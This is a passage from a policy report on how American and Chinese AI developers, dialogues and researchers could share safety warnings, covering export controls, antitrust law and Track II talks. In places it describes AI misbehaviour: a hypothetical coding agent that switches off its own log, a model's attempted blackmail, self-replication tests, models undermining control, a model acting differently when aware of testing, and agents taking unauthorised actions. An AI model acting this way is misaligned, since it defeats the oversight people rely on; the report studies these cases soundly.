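Chinese developers also have reason to worry about the US government. The Frontier Model Forum is exploring information sharing with government partners, and Meserole noted that many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, including CAISI. DeepSeek might tell the Forum about a dangerous capability in a new model and later find the information in an American report on why customers should avoid Chinese AI. It would help if the Forum promised not to pass on findings, but it could not protect them from every lawful government demand.

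Export controls are another difficulty. The signatories of the alliance's commitments include Zhipu and Huawei, both on the US Entity List. An American company that sent unpublished training methods to the alliance, knowing the alliance would forward them to all signatories, would probably need a licence. The alliance could leave out the listed companies, but a Chinese industry body would find it hard to tell its members that some of them won't receive a safety warning because they are on an American blacklist. The Forum faces legal questions even when China isn't involved, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share with each other under export control and antitrust law.

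### Competition law

Antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A company runs a fairly low legal risk if it tells others about a fault and leaves each to decide what to do. The risk rises if the companies agree to delay their products, or if they exchange release dates or other commercial plans. A warning between AI developers about a serious fault can lead to such discussions, because the natural next question is whether everyone should postpone their launch.

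The question became more pressing in September 2026, when American executives began to speak publicly about slowing AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. The consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The lawsuit doesn't prove that such an agreement existed, but it gives lawyers a new reason to keep competitors' safety staff from talking to each other.

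OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Amodei had written that coordinating the *pace* of development would need one. The two positions are compatible, since exchanging jailbreaks is very different from agreeing when to train the next model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that specialists were still debating in November whether existing law is enough or companies need clearer official guidance.

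Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that, according to Claims Journal, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber threats, biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The first three would suit an exchange with China, but the fourth shows that the senators had cooperation against Chinese companies in mind. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had earlier secured an exemption in the annual defence bill. That exemption is not known to have become law.

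A link between the two bodies would also have to satisfy Chinese competition law. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, although it allows exemptions for some agreements in the public interest. The safest arrangement in both countries would be for the bodies to share facts about hazards, exclude commercial plans, and let each company make its own release decisions.

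### The test agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned

A failed agreement between two American developers gives some idea of how hard a deeper exchange would be. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding contract to test each other's models for flaws and dangers. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have had access to the other's commercially available models through a programming interface, but not to unreleased models, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

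These were modest terms, and both companies already belonged to the Forum. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they still gave up after reaching the contract stage, for reasons that remain unknown. Ehsan suggests several possibilities. A tester learns where a competitor's safeguards fail, and could use the answers it collects for distillation. A written warning also creates evidence that the company receiving it knew about a danger. Elon Musk said that if a company released a model after a competitor had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

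Ehsan's explanations are guesses, but the point about liability matters for any warning system. A company may prefer not to receive a warning that a court could later use against it. This would make the exchange less effective even if every sender were honest and generous. Giving some legal protection to companies that promptly investigate warnings would reduce the problem, but general immunity would remove a good reason to act on them.

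Competitors can exchange findings, even though this contract was abandoned. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the results, and the Forum's sharing agreement is still in place. But a one-off test or an agreement limited to a few subjects seems easier to sustain than a binding contract for regular access. Such a contract would be harder still between an American and a Chinese developer, because Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from using its models.

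### Doing without secrecy

The two sides could avoid the confidentiality problem by assuming that both governments will read everything. The Forum and the AI Industry Alliance would each name a technical contact and pass on only findings that would be safe to publish. In the hypothetical case, the Forum's contact would write that a coding agent had learnt to switch off its log on long jobs, and that other developers should test for this. The message would contain no controlled training method or instructions for an attacker. The alliance could forward it to every signatory, including Zhipu.

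Company A could publish the same message, but it would be more likely to reach Company B's engineers through a named contact whose job is to forward warnings. The contact could also send back a question or a correction. Such a link would be no use for sharing an unrepaired security flaw or a detailed biological test, which must be kept confidential.

Shared standards would make these short messages more informative. In November 2026 the Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it with the system that security specialists use to score software flaws. The scale combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. If both sides understood the scale, the Forum could tell the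 alliance how serious a jailbreak was without revealing its wording.

The scale is still preliminary, and the Frontier Model Forum has yet to establish whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Chinese testers could help test this by rating jailbreaks that are already public. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments from outside organisations until 21 December 2026, and it does not exclude Chinese ones. Neither the alliance nor any Chinese developer is known to have replied.

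## What do meetings between American and Chinese scientists pass on?

Meetings between American and Chinese scientists have produced agreed principles, a shared vocabulary and lists of research priorities. There is no public sign that participants have shared an unpublished safety finding, but most of the talks are private and someone may have mentioned one informally. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance contributed to a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, but DeepSeek does not appear in any published list of participants.

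Concordia AI counts 12 sets of unofficial talks on AI safety between China and the West, according to the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel. The four series described below show most clearly what such talks can pass on.

### Red lines from the International Dialogues

Four senior computer scientists convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The group met again in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, supports the series. Each meeting ends with a short public statement.

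The Beijing statement proposed "red lines" that would ban developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice, the scientists added that developers should have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross such lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also asked experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting.

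The Shanghai statement came closest to discussing findings. It said some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control, and it gave examples. The signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, which had disclosed Claude's attempted blackmail two months earlier, and Pan Xudong, who led Fudan's self-replication tests. Both results were already public, and no new experiment is known to have come out of the meeting.

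IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists signatories from a few other developers. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a co-founder of StepFun signed in Shanghai. Nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba. But the scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials and company executives after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, according to the series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

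### Memos and war games

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began their Track II talks on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, some in third countries and some online. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, led the American team. The participants who have spoken publicly about the talks come from universities and think tanks, and no developer is known to have sent staff.

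These talks are mostly about military AI, so a fault in a commercial coding agent would be slightly off the subject, but their methods would suit it. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the talks, explained the memos' purpose in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Americans who believe that Chinese developers don't understand the hazards will expect them to rush, and will be tempted to neglect safeguards themselves. The memos gave each team evidence that the other knew about the hazards.

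The two sides also played war games about accidents with AI-enabled weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.

In August 2024, American and Chinese participants published a glossary of AI terms. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said the group that worked on it had looked for a common definition of phrases such as "meaningful human control" and had also tried to learn why the two countries understood them differently. Two years later, the two governments still used different names when they announced their own AI dialogue.

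### Company staff in Geneva

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to private meetings in Geneva with people from Tsinghua and Chinese state institutions in July and October 2023. The participants discussed the risks of AI and how to encourage investment in safety research, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which cites a Financial Times report. The organisers had told the American, British and Chinese governments in advance.

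DailyAI reports that the main Chinese developers, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, stayed away, and that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part. An American engineer who described a fault in Geneva would therefore have told professors and officials. Some professors are close to industry. For example, Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, also teaches at Tsinghua. But someone would still have had to pass the warning on to the developers. The participants published no statement, so outsiders know little about what the meetings achieved.

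### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore meetings bring together the widest group of developers. The first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, in April 2025, produced a list of research priorities endorsed by over 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The second, in May 2026, drew people from 13 countries. Its report, the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Some, such as Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, do technical safety research. Britain, Japan and South Korea sent staff from their AI safety institutes, but the list includes nobody from CAISI.

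The Consensus says it is in the interest of all companies and nations to "share certain safety information, even when they believe themselves to be competitors". Its reasons are that accidents can do harm across borders and turn the public against AI everywhere. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety. It suggests that the most suitable subjects for sharing include methods of verification, standards for managing risk, evaluations, and the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

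This is a cautious recommendation. The word "certain" leaves open what a company should share, and the Consensus makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. It sets no deadline and does not specify who should receive the information. Bengio and colleagues describe the Consensus as a scientific agreement on research priorities and "not a policy document", so an Alibaba researcher's name on the list does not commit Alibaba to anything.

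The priorities themselves are much more detailed. They include tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested, and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model so that nobody can easily train it back in. The Consensus cites published findings in support. For example, evaluators at Apollo Research found that a Claude model remarked so often on being tested that they could not treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence. A researcher in Hangzhou could have read this without going to Singapore, but Chinese researchers may have learned at the meeting which of the many published results their American colleagues took seriously.

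A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, based partly on what leading developers already do. This is the closest any of the four series has come to passing on safeguards. One principle, "least privilege", is to give an agent only the access it needs for its task. If Company B had applied it to its coding agent, the agent might not have had permission to switch off its own log.

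| Series | Developers whose staff took part or signed | Agreed principles | Research priorities | Unpublished findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues | Anthropic, Zhipu, ByteDance, StepFun | Red lines, safety assurance, incident reporting | In general terms | None known |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | None known | Human control of nuclear launch decisions | None published, but a shared glossary | None known |
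| Geneva company meetings | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere | None published | None published | None known |
| Singapore exchanges | Most leading American and several Chinese developers | Ten for managing agents | Detailed | None known |

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The effect participants cite most often is the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024. Kahl said two months later that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had revealed agreement on this aim, and that the participants were proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the talks, gave the glossary some of the credit.

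Both men had an interest in the talks' success, and *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia AI's newsletter, instead attributes the agreement to the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The timing fits either account. The principle was simple, and the United States had already adopted it for its own weapons in 2022, so American officials did not need professors to suggest it. The unofficial talks could plausibly still have helped by showing them that Chinese experts would accept it, but neither government has said where the idea for a joint statement came from.

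The statement is also a poor guide to whether such talks could pass on a warning, because it revealed nothing about either country's weapons, didn't define human control, and included no way to check it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to extend the statement to Britain, France and Russia and add detailed procedures for assessing risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

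### Effects on institutions and developers

The idea of red lines may have influenced Chinese testing. Nine months after the Beijing statement listed self-replication as a red line, the Fudan team said in the title of its paper that AI had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". Two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the Venice statement, and the following July their laboratory published tests that covered most of the Beijing list and included their own red lines. However, American developers were already testing for many of the same dangers, and "red line" is a common phrase, so the laboratory could have arrived at its framework without the Dialogues.

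There is better evidence of an effect on institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of CnAISDA traces the association to a group that included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying, all regular signatories of the Dialogues' statements. The Dialogues would have given them practice in explaining to foreigners how Chinese experts view extreme risks, which is much of what CnAISDA does. But the study concludes that the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions, which it might have wanted even without the Dialogues.

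It is harder to find a developer that changed a model because of these meetings. Zhipu is a useful test because its chief executive signed the Beijing statement, which listed enabling cyberattacks as a red line. In 2026 CAISI found that the company's GLM-5.2 never refused when asked to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The signature seems to have had little influence on what GLM-5.2 would do for an attacker, though a defender of the Dialogues could say that the scientists had far more powerful systems in mind.

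The incident channel has a similarly uncertain origin. The Venice scientists called for incident reporting in 2024, and in May 2026 Xiao Qian, a founding member of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, proposed a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. The American government made its own proposal four months later. By then several think tanks had published similar ideas, so it is unclear which of these proposals, if any, the officials had read.

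### What critics say

One complaint is that the same people keep meeting. Seven people signed all four IDAIS statements, and two of them run organisations that work on AI safety. Eight of the 14 members of the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus had signed at least one of those statements. Such a group can reach agreement quickly because its members mostly agreed beforehand, and it may misjudge what everyone else would accept.

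A small poll by Kimmel supports this concern. He asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in Track II talks or AI safety, to rate 12 topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about almost everything. Kimmel found the respondents mainly through his own contacts, so the poll shows little beyond a difference between these two groups. The former officials may also be too pessimistic, since most of them based their ratings on talks about other subjects.

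The participants also have no authority. Asia Society points out that no single American institution clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China about risk. A professor who came home with a warning would struggle to find an official who could act on it. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in October that official talks matter because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

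Since the talks carry no unpublished data, critics can also ask what they add beyond reading published work. For example, on 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Nine days later Dong Ting, a member of the Brookings–Tsinghua group, cited the result in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), for which she needed only the public report.

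Finally, a meeting is a chance to gather intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official, who favours official talks partly because they help Washington see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and who mentioned exploiting the vulnerabilities. A Chinese engineer who reads this has good reason not to mention an unrepaired fault, and American visits to China's nuclear laboratories give some historical grounds for suspicion. Singer, who runs Track II talks himself, suggests a sensible limit in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He would let the two sides discuss how to organise a team that tries to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts that extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge of biology.

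### Acquaintance

Defenders of the talks cite benefits other than warning of danger. R. David Edelman, a member of the American team, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that unofficial experts can explore ideas that governments remain free to disown. They also have time for long discussions, which officials don't. His colleague Ryan Hass adds that sudden progress sometimes follows meetings that seem to achieve nothing, so one seemingly unproductive round is a poor reason to stop.

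The best argument for these meetings is that people who already know each other can pass on a warning later. Meserole, who now runs the Frontier Model Forum, credits private conversations and dinners with building trust, and thinks the friendships made before the pandemic helped the talks survive when they moved online. He served on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Hu Naying of CAICT, who chairs a governance group in China's AI Industry Alliance, contributed to it. If the Forum's members wanted Chinese developers to check their own agents for a fault, Meserole would know whom to ask.

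The people who have come to know each other through these meetings are still mostly professors, policy specialists and heads of organisations. The engineer who decides how Company B trains its agent is unlikely to have been at any of the dinners. The meetings are also too far apart for urgent news. The International Dialogues were four to ten months apart, and Company B plans to release its weights in six weeks. Someone who had met the right person in Singapore would have to write to them directly.

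## Can researchers with ties to both countries carry warnings informally?

A researcher with friends at a developer in the other country could pass on a warning faster than any institution. But someone who did so without their employer's permission could lose their job or even face prosecution. No such warning is publicly known, though a private phone call would leave no public trace.

### How many people have such ties?

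Most counts of Chinese researchers in American AI are based on papers at the NeurIPS conference and treat the country of an author's first degree as a rough guide to origin. By this measure, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, up from 27 per cent in 2019, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Both figures cover universities and companies together, and no figure is known for OpenAI or Anthropic alone.

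Most Chinese-origin AI researchers already established in the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them in companies. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot in 2023. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, so he has former co-authors in the United States who could write to him directly.

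Recent graduates seem more willing to go home. The Economist reported that 12 per cent of Chinese NeurIPS researchers with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China in 2019, and 28 per cent in 2025. This is consistent with the finding that 87 of 100 stayed, because those 100 people already had positions in the United States. The trend extends beyond AI. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, counts 1,409 scientists returning in 2022, up from 31 in 2004.

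Eighty of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers have been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of those eighty are now in China, according to *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution. DeepSeek's engineers therefore have dozens of possible links to American laboratories, but 145 of the 271 authors whose careers could be traced had only ever worked at Chinese institutions and would have to rely on someone else's contacts.

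New ties may become rarer. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019, and that more of them now stay there to study and work.

### What a friend can do

Suppose a researcher at Company A, the Californian developer whose coding agent switches off its log, once shared an office with the engineer who trains Company B's agent in Hangzhou. The researcher has also trained such models, so he can tell a serious fault from a harmless oddity. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education (*Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, 2026) that researchers who move take tacit knowledge with them, such as a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Lee was raising a concern for the United States, but the same sense would help the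 researcher judge what his friend needs to hear.

He also knows whom to call, so his message would not end up with the sales department. And she is more likely to believe him, which matters most before she has tested her own agent. She could also ask him which jobs had triggered the fault.

But she would still have to persuade superiors who have never met him. He might know only part of what Company A had found, and he could not promise further help.

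### The two Yangs

American and Chinese nuclear scientists first made contact partly through friendships of this kind. Hecker traces one to Copenhagen in 1964, where Yang Fujia, a physicist from Fudan University, worked in the same research group as the American Ray Nix. Nix later joined the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the two stayed in touch. In July 1978 Yang visited the laboratory with a Chinese scientific delegation and gave a talk about an ancient sword.

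C. N. Yang, a Chinese-American Nobel laureate, was another link. He had persuaded Premier Zhou Enlai to set up China's high-energy physics programme, and he knew Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, from the University of Chicago. At a Washington reception in January 1979, Yang and Agnew had dinner with a Chinese physicist whom Agnew knew as K. C. Wang. Wang asked Agnew about his interests, and Agnew replied "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

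The dinner led to an invitation to China, which Yang Fujia sent through his contacts at Los Alamos. Agnew spoke at Fudan in 1980, and Yang later arranged his visit to China's nuclear test site. In 1988 Yang brought five Chinese weapons scientists to Los Alamos.

These contacts depended on official consent as well as friendship. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had asked Agnew to host the 1978 delegation, and the two governments established full diplomatic relations in January 1979. Agnew visited the test site as a private citizen, but he took a Chinese request for help back to officials in Washington. Yang, a Chinese professor, could hardly have opened a secret test site on his own authority. He had close ties to the weapons programme, which were little known even in China until an obituary described them in 2022.

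Yang explained the Chinese rules to Hecker in 1994. If Hecker came as a scientist, he could deal directly with the weapons academy, but if he came as an official, he had to go through a military commission in Beijing. Yang added that there could be "no mixing" of the two. No AI developer or government is known to have given its staff similar guidance on when they may use a friendship to warn of a hazard.

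Some of the friendships outlasted the official exchanges between the laboratories. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes workshops that Stanford University held with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, building on relationships from the 1990s. The organisers largely avoided disputes over intellectual property by discussing the threats a security system must meet rather than its design.

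### Risks in the United States

The case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, shows how badly suspicion can go wrong. On 6 March 1999 the New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from the laboratory, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Lee for security violations. Nine months later, prosecutors charged him with moving restricted information to an easily accessible computer. Hecker recounts that they justified his solitary confinement by arguing that his release would threaten the nuclear balance, and that the judge apologised on releasing him. The newspaper later admitted that it had trusted government sources too much. Lee had violated security rules, but officials had treated him as a spy without proof.

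The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, made many more scientists feel at risk. Its stated purpose was to counter economic espionage, but it also led to charges against academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. Many other high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers collapsed, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. The official who ended the programme said he had found no evidence of bias in its prosecutions, but acknowledged that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

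In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Yu Xie of Princeton University and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent that winter and found that 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. It is also hard to tell how many scientists left because of the programme, since China was offering them larger research budgets at the same time.

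The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported that many people in Silicon Valley fear that Chinese nationals will steal trade secrets. The fear has some basis. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. But more than a third of the top researchers at American institutions come from China, so a handful of convictions is a poor reason to suspect any one of them.

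Developers have also tightened security for all their staff. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had limited access to its most sensitive algorithms and new products. On one project, employees had to check that colleagues were on the team before discussing it in a shared office. Engineers working under such rules are unlikely to feel free to tell a friend in China about a project's faults.

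Suspicion also affects people before their careers begin. According to The Economist, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. Some of those students might have become friends whom an engineer could later call with a warning.

### Travel limits in China

The Chinese government now restricts foreign travel by some of the people an American would most want to reach. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* (2026) reported that the limits cover some founders, senior researchers and executives, chosen for their importance to national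 technology priorities and not by job title alone. In September InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, summarised a further Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of certain executives also needed permission. These accounts rest on anonymous sources, so the number of people affected is unknown.

Published rules that took effect on 15 September go further. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that the government can stop citizens from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological security" or break the rules on technology exports. An engineer who shared an unpublished fix, wrongly believing it was not restricted technology, could be barred from leaving China. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders would learn how widely the government applies the rules only from actual cases.

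Travel limits make private conversations in person harder, and people who need permission for every trip have good reason to avoid foreign contacts they would struggle to explain. The limits do not prevent phone calls, however, and nobody is known to have received an exit ban for sharing an AI safety finding.

### The NeurIPS dispute

Former classmates can easily talk at conferences, but in March 2026 NeurIPS nearly excluded many Chinese researchers. It announced that it would refuse papers from any institution under US sanctions. Its earlier ban had covered only institutions on a Treasury list often used against militants and drug traffickers. Baptista reported for Reuters that the China Association for Science and Technology responded by refusing to fund trips to the conference. NeurIPS soon reversed the change, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and apologised. Its current rule,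 *Institutional Eligibility*, again excludes only institutions and people on the Treasury list and those affiliated with them.

The dispute continued after the reversal. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that Chinese professional bodies were still withholding funding and that some Chinese scientists had declined to help run the review of papers.

The 2026 NeurIPS conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller official sites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). A Chinese researcher who cannot get an American visa could attend in Australia or France, but would still need money for the trip and, in some cases, permission to leave China.

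### Published work, unpublished hazards and trade secrets

Discussing published research is different from disclosing an unpublished hazard or leaking trade secrets, though people often confuse them. The table shows how the difference applies to the researcher at Company A, assuming that Company B is not on the US Entity List and that he has no permission to speak.

| What he tells his friend | Is it lawful? | Would a careful employee risk it? |
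|---|---|---|
| A published paper shows that agents can switch off their logs | Yes | Yes |
| Company A's agent did this on long jobs, so she should check hers | Export law usually allows it, but it probably breaks his employment contract | No, not without permission |
| Company A's unpublished code and training method | Usually not, because they are probably trade secrets | No |

*Discussing published work* is useful because it can point people to findings they missed. For example, anyone who noticed the overlooked passage in Alibaba's ROME paper could have sent the page number to a friend at an American developer.

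*Warning someone about an unpublished hazard* is harder to classify. American law protects information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Knowing what went wrong can have such value because it helps a competitor avoid the same mistake, so even a two-sentence warning might contain a trade secret. To convict a researcher of theft, prosecutors would also have to prove that he meant someone other than the owner to profit and knew that the owner would be harmed. A researcher who was only trying to prevent an accident would have a good defence, but he might still lose his job and have to defend himself in court.

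Whistleblower protection would probably not help him, because the federal trade secrets law protects people who confidentially report a suspected crime to American officials or a lawyer, and he would be telling an engineer in Hangzhou. His friend would take a similar risk if she replied with an unpublished finding of her own, because in 2021 China made it a separate crime to illegally give trade secrets to foreign organisations or individuals.

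A warning can lead to a leak of trade secrets. Once the engineer believes that her agent has the fault, she will naturally ask how Company A fixed it. If he explains the unpublished training method, he gives away what his employer most wants to protect. If she is a Chinese citizen working beside him in San Francisco, the explanation could also count as a deemed export.

A careful researcher would therefore ask Company A's managers first. They could approve a short text, record what he sent and let him call his friend. This would take longer than a private call, but the warning would still come from someone she trusts. The managers need not choose a Chinese-born employee, who would face more suspicion if anything went wrong. Nix, after all, was an American who had shared a laboratory with Yang. If the managers refused, the researcher could still press them to publish the finding.
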